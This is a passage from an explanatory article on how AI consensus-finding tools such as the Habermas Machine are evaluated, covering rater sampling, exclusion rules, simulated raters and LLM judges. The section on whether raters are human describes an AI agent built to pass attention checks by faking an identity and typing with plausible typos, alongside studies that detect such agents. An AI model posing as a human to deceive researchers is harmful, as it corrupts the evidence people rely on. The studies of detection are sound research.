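| A lottery | The Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly | UK residents willing to join three sessions | Too few people with little time or interest in politics |

A quota fixes the share of raters with a given trait and leaves other traits to chance. The abortion study had quotas for gender and past vote but not for age, and it ended up with too many people between 25 and 44. The Supernotes survey took equal numbers from the left and the right, which is good for comparing the two sides, but its averages leave out people in the center.

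The best pool of raters depends on the claim being tested. Contributors' ratings decide whether X shows a note, so contributors are the right raters for a claim that X will show it. Their ratings are a poor guide to what ordinary readers think of the note, so the Birdwatch team surveyed other users.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

The main check on the crowdworkers was a virtual citizens' assembly. Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit experienced in running citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people by stratified lottery who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. A full citizens' assembly also hears from experts and gathers facts, but this one only held discussions.

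Assembly members used the Habermas Machine in small groups, as the crowdworkers had, and three earlier results held up. Members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as crowdworkers did and preferred the revised statements to the first ones, and their groups were less divided afterward. The machine's training data came from crowdworkers, so the assembly also tested it on a new kind of rater.

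The assembly did not repeat the comparison with human mediators, which was a separate study with crowdworkers. It followed the procedure of the main experiments, which had no human mediator. It also had no control group that only read one another's opinions, so some of the growth in agreement could have come from an hour of thinking about the questions. The article reports no ablation for the assembly, so it is unclear how well the approval predictor itself worked for people unlike those it had learned from.

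All the groups discussed the same nine questions, three per session, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
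| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong only for prisons and asylum, where *p* was below 0.001. The other three shifts were barely significant at the 5% level, in an exploratory analysis of nine questions. Views on Brexit didn't change. On free childcare from birth, opposition rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not significant.

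The groups could have moved together because the machine's statements leaned one way. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people moved (*p* = 0.15), but the estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

A lottery can still produce a biased sample, because people can turn down the invitation. Those who accept probably have more free time and enjoy discussing politics more than those who refuse. Tessler and colleagues don't report in the article how many people declined or how many members attended all three sessions. With 200 people, each percentage in the table also has a margin of error of about seven points as an estimate of UK opinion.

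### What weighting can repair

Researchers can also correct an unrepresentative sample after collecting it by giving some raters more weight than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters are under 40, but only half of the country's adults are under 40. To match the population, each younger rater gets a weight of 0.625 and each older rater a weight of 2.5. If the system wins 60% of comparisons among younger raters and 45% among older ones, its overall win rate is 57% before weighting and 52.5% after.

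The correction costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on 20 people. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of rater *i*, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{156.25}=64$$

The 100 raters therefore provide about as much information as 64 raters with equal weights.

Propensity weighting adjusts for several traits at once. A statistical model estimates how likely someone with a given combination of traits is to be in the sample, and raters with unlikely combinations count for more. Tessler and colleagues report similar results after weighting their crowdworkers this way. They cite the part of their supplement on the mediator experiment, so the weighting apparently covers the one important comparison that the assembly left out.

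That makes it less likely that the machine beat the mediators only because the sample had the wrong mix of ages or regions. But weighting can only give more influence to the older crowdworkers in the sample. If they differ from older people who never do online studies, the result will still be wrong.

### Why a balanced sample may still agree

Balancing a sample by age and region makes it resemble the country's population, but doesn't ensure that a given group of five will disagree about anything. A retired farmer in Wales and a student in London may both want a higher minimum wage.

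In many rounds of the 2022 study, all the group members who had a view were on the same side from the start. Bakker and colleagues had members rate a one-sentence position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads," before anyone wrote an opinion. Excluding neutral answers, groups had at least one dissenter in 50.6% of rounds on familiar topics and 37.1% on unfamiliar ones.

If a share *p* of the pool supports a position and groups form at random, all five members of a group are on the same side with probability *p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵. For different splits, this gives:

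| Split in the pool | Groups of five that start on one side | Groups of four that start on one side |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 6% | 13% |
| 60–40 | 9% | 16% |
| 75–25 | 24% | 32% |
| 87–13 | 50% | 57% |

The 2022 groups disagreed about as often as they would have if every question had split the pool 87 to 13, though the real splits surely varied, with some much closer to even. Groups that discussed unfamiliar topics disagreed less often, partly because they had four members instead of five. In the Habermas Machine's main experiments, 77% of rounds began with a disagreement, which corresponds to a split of about 75 to 25.

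The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of people. Bakker and colleagues removed questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it also removed some of the disputes on which common ground is hardest to find. Support can also vary widely between questions within one balanced sample. Before the assembly's discussions, 77% of members supported a higher minimum wage and 39% supported easier entry for asylum seekers. If nobody had been neutral, about 27% of random groups of five would have started out in full agreement on wages and 9% on asylum.

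A high approval share is easy to get in a group that already agrees, and Bakker and colleagues suspect that the similarity of their participants raised agreement with every version they tested. Win rates seem less affected. The system's best statement beat the best human opinion 66% of the time on more divisive questions and 63% on less divisive ones, so its lead doesn't come from the questions where agreement was easy.

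Researchers who want raters who disagree have to recruit them deliberately. They can ask people's views on the issue in advance and put both sides in every group, or at least report results for divided groups separately, as Bakker and colleagues did for unanimous support.

### Which raters do researchers throw out?

Some paid participants click at random, and their ratings add noise that can hide a real difference between two statements. To find them, Bakker and colleagues had everyone rate each statement twice, in a new random order the second time. They then calculated a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a measure of consistency, for each person:

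$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{average gap between the two ratings of the same statement}}{\text{average gap expected by chance}}$$

The gap expected by chance comes from pairing each of the person's first ratings with all of their second ratings. A kappa of 1 means the person repeated every rating exactly, and 0 means the repeats were no closer than chance. The researchers dropped everyone below 0.6, which left 1,164 of the 1,687 people in the evaluation data, or 69%. They chose that cutoff because participants in the early training data fell into two clusters, with 0.6 roughly between them.

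The rule is harder on people with lukewarm opinions. Here are two invented raters, with their first and second ratings of four statements:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with strong views | 1, then 2 | 7, then 7 | 1, then 1 | 7, then 6 | 0.83 |
| Lukewarm rater | 3, then 4 | 4, then 4 | 3, then 3 | 4, then 3 | 0 |

Both raters change their ratings of statements 1 and 4 by one point. The first rater passes easily because one point is small compared with the gap between 1 and 7, but the lukewarm rater fails because all their ratings are within a point of each other.

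If the lukewarm rater is in a group with four people like the first one, Statement 2 gets four 7s and a 4, so its mean is 6.4 and 80% of the group approve. Once the researchers drop the lukewarm rater, the mean rises to 7 and approval becomes unanimous, although nobody has changed their mind.

Unanimity can rise even if the rule drops people at random, because fewer people have to agree. If each of five members independently agrees with a probability of 80%, all five agree in 33% of rounds. If each member also has a 31% chance of being dropped, everyone who remains agrees in about 48% of rounds. The 2022 system's 40.8% rate of unanimous support could be inflated in this way if it counts only the members who passed the consistency check. The rates for the versions it was compared with would be inflated too, so its lead over them is more reliable than the rate itself.

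The abortion study's rule against AI-written and careless answers removed far fewer people, six of 110 from the first survey and seven of 110 from the second. The rule doesn't depend on how people rated the statements, so it can't exclude someone for wavering about one of them. It could still remove people who write little because they don't care much about the issue.

The share of excluded raters limits how wrong a result can be. Suppose 80% of the remaining raters approve of a statement. If researchers excluded 31% of the sample, approval in the full sample could be from 55% to 86%, depending on whether the excluded raters would have approved. If they excluded 6%, the range would be only 75% to 81%.

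Bakker and colleagues also removed participants who ran out of time more than once, and the system never received the opinion of anyone who missed the five-minute limit for writing it. The Habermas Machine's published charts of group agreement include only rounds in which all five members were present before and after the discussion. If people who dislike the process are more likely to leave, those charts make the process look more successful than it was.

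Tessler and colleagues registered their exclusion rules in advance. Testing people's consistency on unrelated statements would also stop the group statement from affecting whose ratings count. Researchers could report the result with and without the excluded raters so that readers can judge the effect of any rule.

### Are the raters human?

Researchers who exclude careless raters can't safely assume, as they usually do, that everyone left is a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. The agent took on an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with plausible typos. One question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

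Westwood's demonstration shows what an agent can do, but doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that the paper lumps together three problems. Some people use AI to help with their answers, some give an agent a link and let it complete a survey, and an agent might in theory keep up an account on a survey site without human help. They write that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that the third is much harder because the sites track identities and behavior over time. One of the reply's five authors works for the survey site Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in playing down the threat, but the distinction is still useful.

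The best estimate so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often did. These are the shares of participants who failed at least one of the five:

| Source of participants | Failed at least one test |
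|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not significant. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Mechanical Turk participants seemed to find using AI in surveys much more acceptable than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged answers.

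These tests can miss people who only get help from AI, which seems to be much more common. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, and people who admit to using one may not do so every time. Still, even if nearly everyone on Prolific is human, many may submit opinions that aren't entirely their own.

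AI-written answers are an especially serious problem for consensus search, because it starts from written opinions. Zulkey (2024), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes such answers as "suspiciously nice." If several members of a group submit them, the group will seem closer to agreement than it is, and the system will search for wording that suits the chatbot's version of their views. The members' ratings may reveal the mismatch if they read and rate the statement themselves.

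Agents that also do the rating would be a bigger problem. Suppose people like two statements equally, but agents always choose the AI-written one. That statement wins 53% of the time if agents make up 6% of the raters, 56% if they make up 12%, and about 70% if they make up 41%. The Habermas Machine also won 56% of the time against human mediators. Real agents wouldn't be so consistent, but a small lead from a poorly screened survey site is weak evidence of what people prefer.

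The older studies are less vulnerable to this objection. Bakker and colleagues collected their data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they disabled pasting in the box where people wrote their opinions. The Habermas Machine experiments ran between January and August 2023, when chatbots were easy to get but agents that could complete a whole survey were not. In the August 2024 abortion study, the researchers excluded nine of 220 people for apparent AI use. They probably missed others, since a chatbot's answer is obvious only when someone pastes it carelessly.

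A new study would need to name its survey site and detection tests, and report the share of people who failed them. Stricter screening isn't always better, because it can exclude real people. On at least one of the 12 tests, more than 16% of the people who took it in person failed.

### From one country to another

Human raters can also live outside the country being studied. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who take surveys they don't qualify for, some of them using Mechanical Turk accounts bought on Facebook. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. They could enter a study of "UK residents" and rate a statement about British politics that they could barely read.

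Even if the raters are genuine UK residents, the result may not hold in other countries. Tessler and colleagues write that they don't know whether their findings would generalize, though they see no reason to think they depend on anything special about the UK. The approval predictor is the part most likely to fail elsewhere, because it learned from British participants which opinions go with which preferences, and those patterns may differ in a country with other parties and institutions. For example, someone who praises public healthcare in Britain may be defending a service that most people already support, while someone who says the same thing in the US may be taking a side in a partisan dispute.

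Neither the dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders nor the 13-country check of X's viewpoint factor shows whether a predictor trained on one public can choose statements for another. To test that, researchers could recruit groups in a second country and have them discuss local questions in their own language. Each group would rate three statements from the same set of candidates: one chosen by the British predictor, one by a predictor trained on local ratings, and one at random. If the British predictor's choice beat the random one, what it learned from British ratings would have carried over. If only the local predictor's choice beat the random one, the method would still work abroad, but it would need training data from each country.

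## Can simulated raters replace human ones?

Survey sites try to keep AI agents out, but some researchers use them in place of human raters. Recruiting people takes time and money, and every new version of a system needs new ratings. A language model can read someone's written opinion and rate a thousand statements on that person's behalf in minutes. In some papers on consensus search, simulated ratings are the only evidence that a statement would win approval.

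### When the judge also chose the statement

In the simplest case, the same approval predictor is used to choose a statement and to evaluate it. In the earlier invented example, the predictor was used to pick the best of 16 candidates. It predicted 80% approval for that statement, but the true figure was 64%. Running it again would still give 80%. A bigger simulated jury, like the one used to choose the Supernotes, doesn't help, because every juror's rating comes from the same predictor.

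A second model would correct the estimate if its errors were unrelated to the first model's. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may overrate the same statements. If both models' errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the second model's estimate depends on how closely the errors correlate:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Second model's estimate for the winner | True approval |
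|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 64% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% |

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the overestimate remains. That much overlap is plausible, since the two GPT-4o predictors in the follow-up to the abortion study shared half of their mistakes.

A judge's ratings can also depend on which model wrote the text. Low and colleagues first used only a GPT model to judge their consensus statements, some of which were written by GPT and some by Google's Gemini. The win rates changed noticeably depending on which model had written each of the statements being compared. They then switched to two judges and had one Gemini model write all the statements. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show what people would think of the statements.

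### A search that maximizes its own test score

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, an October 2025 paper by Carter Blair and Kate Larson, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Their method builds a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, favoring wording that a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rates as probable even given the opinion that fits the wording worst.

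Blair and Larson first checked whether these probabilities correlate with approval, using the opinions of 42 people from the abortion study and their ratings of five statements. For each person, they asked the model to paraphrase the opinion, measured how probable each statement was as the paraphrase, and compared that ranking with the person's ratings. They repeated this with only the last quarter, half and three-quarters of the opinion. The correlation rose as the model received more of the text, but they call it "somewhat low" even with the full opinion.

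The test is also small. With only five statements per person, correlations vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average over 42 people is uncertain by about 0.08. The probability of a paraphrase measures how close a statement is to what someone wrote, but a person who asks for a smoking ban everywhere may accept a compromise that poorly paraphrases that opinion.

The paper's main comparisons involve no human ratings of the new statements. Blair and Larson took three questions from the Habermas Machine data and scored each statement by its perplexity, again for the participant it fits worst. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the wording a higher probability. Their best method, beam search, keeps several promising partial statements as it writes. Its statements had an average perplexity of 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for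 the original Habermas Machine's statements.

But beam search chooses words by this same score, calculated by the same model. The original Habermas Machine used a different model and chose statements by predicted rankings, so its poor perplexity is weak evidence about what people would prefer. Blair and Larson acknowledge that the difference in models may explain the poor perplexity.

A further experiment in their appendix is more informative. Another small model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote the statements and guided the searches, and then Llama and GPT-4.1 judged the results too. Lower is better in every column:

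| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank for any participant, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead (tries a few tokens ahead) | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine method, 5 drafts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

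Beam search ranks second by Gemma's score and fifth by Llama's. Going from 5 drafts to 50 improves Gemma's score by 24% and Llama's by only 1%. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, although the averages come from 15 runs per method and scores vary a lot between runs. The best of 50 drafts still ranks first with all three judges, so some of the improvement carries over between models, but nobody has tested whether it carries over to people.

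### Simulated groups agree too often

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares simulated groups with real groups that had discussed the Wason card task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao set aside 100 of the real groups for the test and created an AI agent for each participant. Each agent started with the answer its participant gave before the discussion, and the agents then discussed the puzzle among themselves. They ran on a DeepSeek model in two modes, ordinary chat and step-by-step reasoning.

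In the original records, only 24% of the human groups ended with everyone giving the same answer. That figure is misleadingly low, because about a fifth of participants never posted and the records simply kept their last selection. Shao therefore also looked at the 45 groups in which everyone had spoken:

| | Groups in full agreement | Excess over human groups (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.1% | |
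| Agents, chat mode | 85.2% | 34.1 points (19.3 to 48.9) |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 95.6% | 44.4 points (29.6 to 59.3) |

A comparison based on submitted answers, with 98 groups, gave almost the same excess, 34.0 and 43.9 points. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the results, but the preregistered comparison gave larger gaps of 62 and 72 points.

Agents in the two modes seem to reach agreement differently. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other, agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those agents were mostly influencing one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, because copies of the same model tended to solve the puzzle the same way. The reasoning agents' agreement wasn't a sign of accuracy, since 74% of their groups agreed on a wrong answer when Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle."

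Simulated raters who are too similar to one another would distort a test of consensus search, even if the model predicted each person's average approval correctly. In the earlier example, five members each had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of one another, so all five agreed 33% of the time. If five simulated members always gave the same answer, all five would agree 80% of the time. Running more simulated groups would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

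Researchers can't use the 34 to 44 points as a correction for political discussions, because the puzzle has a right answer for the agents to converge on and a dispute about asylum or abortion doesn't. Shao also replayed five classroom discussions among 20 people in Japan about the ethics of AI in hiring, and the agents stuck to their starting opinions more than the people did. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the error may well go in either direction.

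### Agreement between judges is not agreement with people

Researchers often use several language models as judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with 42 judges, counting variants of the same model, on answers in Indian languages. Their clearest evidence comes from 1,182 answers that three people and five models had each rated. These are the average correlations between two raters:

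| What the raters judged | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality, with checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as people's agreement with each other. Someone who looked only at the models would have thought the panel was as reliable as a human one. On the third criterion, where raters could check the answer, the models' agreement with people was 88% as high. A judge can't look up whether a group can accept a political statement, so the first two criteria are probably the better guide.

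The average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to match. Comparing the models with that average raises their correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, which makes them seem better than people. For a fairer comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues also held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the models with the average of the other two.

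Adding more models helped only up to a point. The researchers extrapolated from the five models to estimate how well an unlimited panel would do. For acceptable language, the estimate is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.40 with the two remaining people, compared with 0.43 for the held-out person. For hallucinations, the two figures are nearly equal. The gaps are small, but they compare an unlimited number of models with one human rater.

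### How well can current models predict individuals?

The most encouraging results come from simulations with a lot of information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and also surveyed them. In the paper's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey that covers politics, religion and family life:

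| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choose the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic information | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given a person's interview and survey answers, the model closes about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. Given only demographics, it is barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, so a simulated panel built from age, race and party is a poor substitute for a real one. Most consensus-search systems have more information about each person than demographics, but less than an interview and survey. The opinions in the Habermas Machine study, for example, averaged 65 words, compared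 with 6,491 for the interviews.

Park and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups, in percentage points:

| Groups compared by | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Some groups are harder to predict simply because their answers change more, which is why the last column matters. With rich information, the remaining gaps were no larger than the differences in how much groups' answers change. Gaps by gender were below one point throughout, and gaps by race were between 1.8 and 3.6 points. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points when the model got more information.

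Predictions for new kinds of questions are much weaker. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the simulated and real answers in 19 new studies. The correlation across people was only 0.20 on average, and it was lower for political outcomes. Predictions were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The weaker predictions for people with strong political views matter because these people may be the most likely to reject a compromise. The main results used GPT-4.1, an older model, but the newer models that the researchers tried did no better overall.

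Simulating many people doesn't solve the problem. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the average simulated answer differed from the average human answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculated that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten real people.

Simulated people's attitudes also track their political ideology more closely than real people's do. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 for the real participants, 0.38 for simulations given interviews and surveys, and 0.57 for those given only demographics. A test with such raters could reject a statement that real people on both sides would accept. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that models got more than 60% right on questions closely tied to party, such as which party is competent, but did worse on questions that depend more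 on personal judgment. Those may be the questions on which cross-party agreement is possible.

Models can still predict people's choices better than a party label can. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained several now outdated models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted new choices better than assuming that people always prefer their own side's proposals.

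### Screening before people rate

Simulated ratings are useful when mistakes do little harm and people make the final judgment. In two experiments with real raters, people preferred the statement a predictor had selected over an unselected one about 60% of the time. That is good enough for discarding weak drafts, but not for certifying a statement.

In the invented example with 16 candidates, relying on the predictor alone gives a statement with 64% approval. If the predictor instead picks its top four and enough people rate those to identify the best, the expected approval rises to about 67%. Having people rate all 16 would give 69%, so screening first gets most of the benefit with a quarter of the human ratings. A fresh group would still have to rate the final choice to avoid the winner's curse.

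Screening can also discard statements that would have pleased people whose ratings the model predicts badly. Adding one or two randomly chosen candidates to the set that people rate checks for this with little extra work and shows how much the predictor contributes.

### Correcting a simulated sample with a real one

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of rating. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, describe a method called prediction-powered inference. It takes the average prediction for a large sample and corrects it by the average error in a small human one:

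$$\text{corrected approval}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)$$

Here *f* is the predicted chance that a person approves, and *y* is 1 if the person approves and 0 if not. The large sample has *N* people with predictions only, and the small one has *n* people with both predictions and actual ratings.

Suppose a model predicts that 72% of 10,000 people would approve of a statement. Another 200 people from the same population rate it. The model predicts 71% approval among them, but only 62% approve. The prediction was 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 72 − 9 = 63%.

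| Source | Estimated approval | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated raters | 72% | Less than 1 point |
| 200 people | 62% | 6.7 points |
| Both, if predictions explain 10% of the variation | 63% | 6.4 points |
| Both, if predictions explain 30% of the variation | 63% | 5.6 points |

The simulated sample is probably the furthest from the truth, even though it looks the most precise. Its margin of error accounts for random variation in which 10,000 people are in the sample, but not for the model's mistakes.

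The correction removes the bias, but the gain in precision is modest. If predictions explain a share *R*² of the variation in people's ratings, *n* people with predictions give about the same precision as *n*/(1 − *R*²) people without them. When *R*² is 10%, 200 people give the precision of about 222. On 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey, Wei and Zhu found an average gain of 2.8% with their best language model, which would give 200 people the precision of about 206. Models trained on earlier waves of the survey gave a gain of 7.5%. These predictions used only demographic and economic information, so a predictor given people's written opinions might do better.

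For consensus search, the 200 people have to rate the winning statement itself. The predictor might show no average bias on ordinary candidates, and checking only those would leave the winner's estimate at 80%. The ratings must also be kept out of the predictor's training data. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that simulated surveys were consistently biased, and that correcting them with a small set of human answers brought the bias below 5%. In its experiments with 1,000 human responses, the best split was 60% to 80% for the correction and the rest for training.

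If the result is the lowest approval rate among the groups, each group also needs its own correction. Suppose the model overestimates approval by 3 points on the left and 15 on the right, and the two sides are equally large. Subtracting the average error of 9 points from both would leave the left's estimate 6 points too low and the right's 6 points too high. With 100 human raters on each side, each side's estimate would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Wei and Zhu warn that the correction becomes unstable in very small groups.

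## Can a statement win approval by saying little?

Even the best sample of human raters can only show that people approve of a statement. They may approve because it leaves out whatever they disagree about, in which case the group is no closer to a decision.

Suppose a town is divided over the 30-mile-per-hour speed limit near its schools. Half of the residents drive to work and half don't. Here are three candidate statements with invented approval figures:

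| Statement | Drivers | Other residents | Mean | Group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: "Streets near schools should be safe for everyone." | 95% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Directional: "The council should lower the speed limit near schools." | 52% | 88% | 70% | 52% |
| Specific: "The council should lower the limit near schools to 20 when children arrive and leave, because slower cars injure fewer people. Cameras should enforce it, and the limit should stay at 30 at other times so that drivers aren't delayed." | 64% | 76% | 70% | 64% |

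The vague statement wins easily whether the aggregation rule takes the mean, the group minimum or the product of the two approval rates, so changing the rule wouldn't help. It is also the only statement that proposes no action for the council. But detail doesn't always reduce support. The specific statement gets 12 points less approval than the directional one among residents who wanted a lower limit all day, and 12 points more among drivers who can accept a lower limit for part of the day.

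The search ends up with vague wording because it compares candidates only on approval. The winner's curse isn't the cause, since the search would still select the vague statement if the predictor made no mistakes. A thousand held-out raters would confirm the statement's high approval.

### Scoring content as well as approval

One precaution is to ask the language model for detail. In the follow-up to the abortion study, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4o to write a "short, strong opinion" with a single clear stance and a very high level of detail. They also set a minimum length of 10 words for the drug reviews and 8 for the comments from Bowling Green. A minimum length is a weak safeguard, since the vague statement about school streets has eight words and would meet the lower minimum.

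Another option is to ask raters about the quality of the text. Quality ratings can differ from agreement, as the 2022 exclusion test showed, but a well-written paragraph may still avoid taking a position. The outside judges in the mediator experiment found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which is some evidence that people didn't prefer them for being vague.

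*Agora*, the March 2026 study of a tool for teaching consensus-finding, directly scored the content of policies written by 44 US university students. The policies covered the minimum wage and whether companies should favor domestic job applicants. An AI had interviewed 90 people about these topics, and GPT-4.1 predicted how much each of them would support a student's policy. Students revised their policies to raise this predicted support, and the students with the most won a $50 bonus. Some students could open each interviewee's profile and hear clips of the person explaining their views. The others could see only the distribution of support.

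Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the statements with a rubric:

| | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (*V*) | 0–1 | Nonsense or sabotage | A real proposal |
| Specificity (*S*) | 0–3 | No clear position | Several connected details, such as an amount and who pays |
| Justification (*J*) | 0–2 | No reason given | A clear reason for the proposal |
| Acknowledgment of other views (*P*) | 0–1 | One-sided | Allows for a competing concern |

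The total runs from 0 to 1:

$$Q=V\times\frac{1}{3}\Bigl(\frac{S}{3}+\frac{J}{2}+P\Bigr)$$

By this formula, the vague speed-limit statement scores 0, the directional one 0.11 and the specific one 1. But because the weights are equal, adding "while respecting the needs of drivers" to the vague statement would raise its score to 0.33, three times that of the directional statement, even though the council still wouldn't know what to do. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the total.

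To check the scoring, two people rated 12 trial statements, discussed their disagreements, revised the instructions and repeated the process twice. Claude's scores for the same statements closely matched theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for specificity, 0.89 for justification, 0.83 for acknowledgment and 0.82 overall. Twelve statements are very few, however. If a yes-or-no score splits them evenly, one disagreement gives a kappa of 0.83 and two give 0.67. The two raters had also used these statements to refine the instructions, so a new set would be a fairer test.

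These are the average scores for the students' policies:

| | With profiles | Support figures only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (0–3) | 1.68 | 1.57 | 0.635 |
| Justification (0–2) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.618 |
| Acknowledgment (0–1) | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Total (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.053 |

Predicted support rose from about 50% to between 70% and 75% in both groups. Students without profiles reached the same support with lower-quality statements, so the researchers conclude that quality and popularity are not equivalent. But about four-fifths of the quality difference came from acknowledging other views, and specificity hardly differed, so the comparison doesn't show that vague statements are more popular.

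The interviews with students are more direct evidence. Two students were trying by hand to word statements so that they won broader support, which a consensus search does automatically. One, who had no profiles, described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning." The other, who had profiles, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better."

We can't tell whether they had discovered something about people or a weakness in the predictor, because nobody rated the finished policies. GPT-4.1's predictions had matched the interviewees' own answers 82% of the time, but that check covered only two simple proposals and doesn't show whether the model overrates vague wording.

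Specificity also depends on the topic. Among students with profiles, it averaged 68 out of 100 for the minimum wage and 44 for hiring. A wage policy is easy to express as a number, and everyone wrote about wages first, when they were presumably less tired. Comparing the specificity of statements is therefore safest when they address the same question.

### The 27 ideals of We the People

We the People, a project by Jigsaw and the polling organization Napolitan Institute, got high approval for very general statements. The institute's founder, Scott Rasmussen, writes in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) that 2,409 people discussed what freedom and equality mean, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. Participants were paid and completed three rounds online in September and October 2025, according to Power 107's *AI polling*. The resulting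 declaration, which Rasmussen presented in April 2026, contains 27 ideals, most with over 80% agreement.

That agreement came from the participants, and neither Jigsaw nor the institute mentions a vote by outsiders. *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026), which counts 26 statements instead of 27, explains that the ratings were used to show how well the AI had captured participants' views. Jigsaw has published software that ranks statements by the agreement a simulated jury predicts, and suggests using the results in "future validation polls." The declaration has not yet been tested in a poll of that kind with new people.

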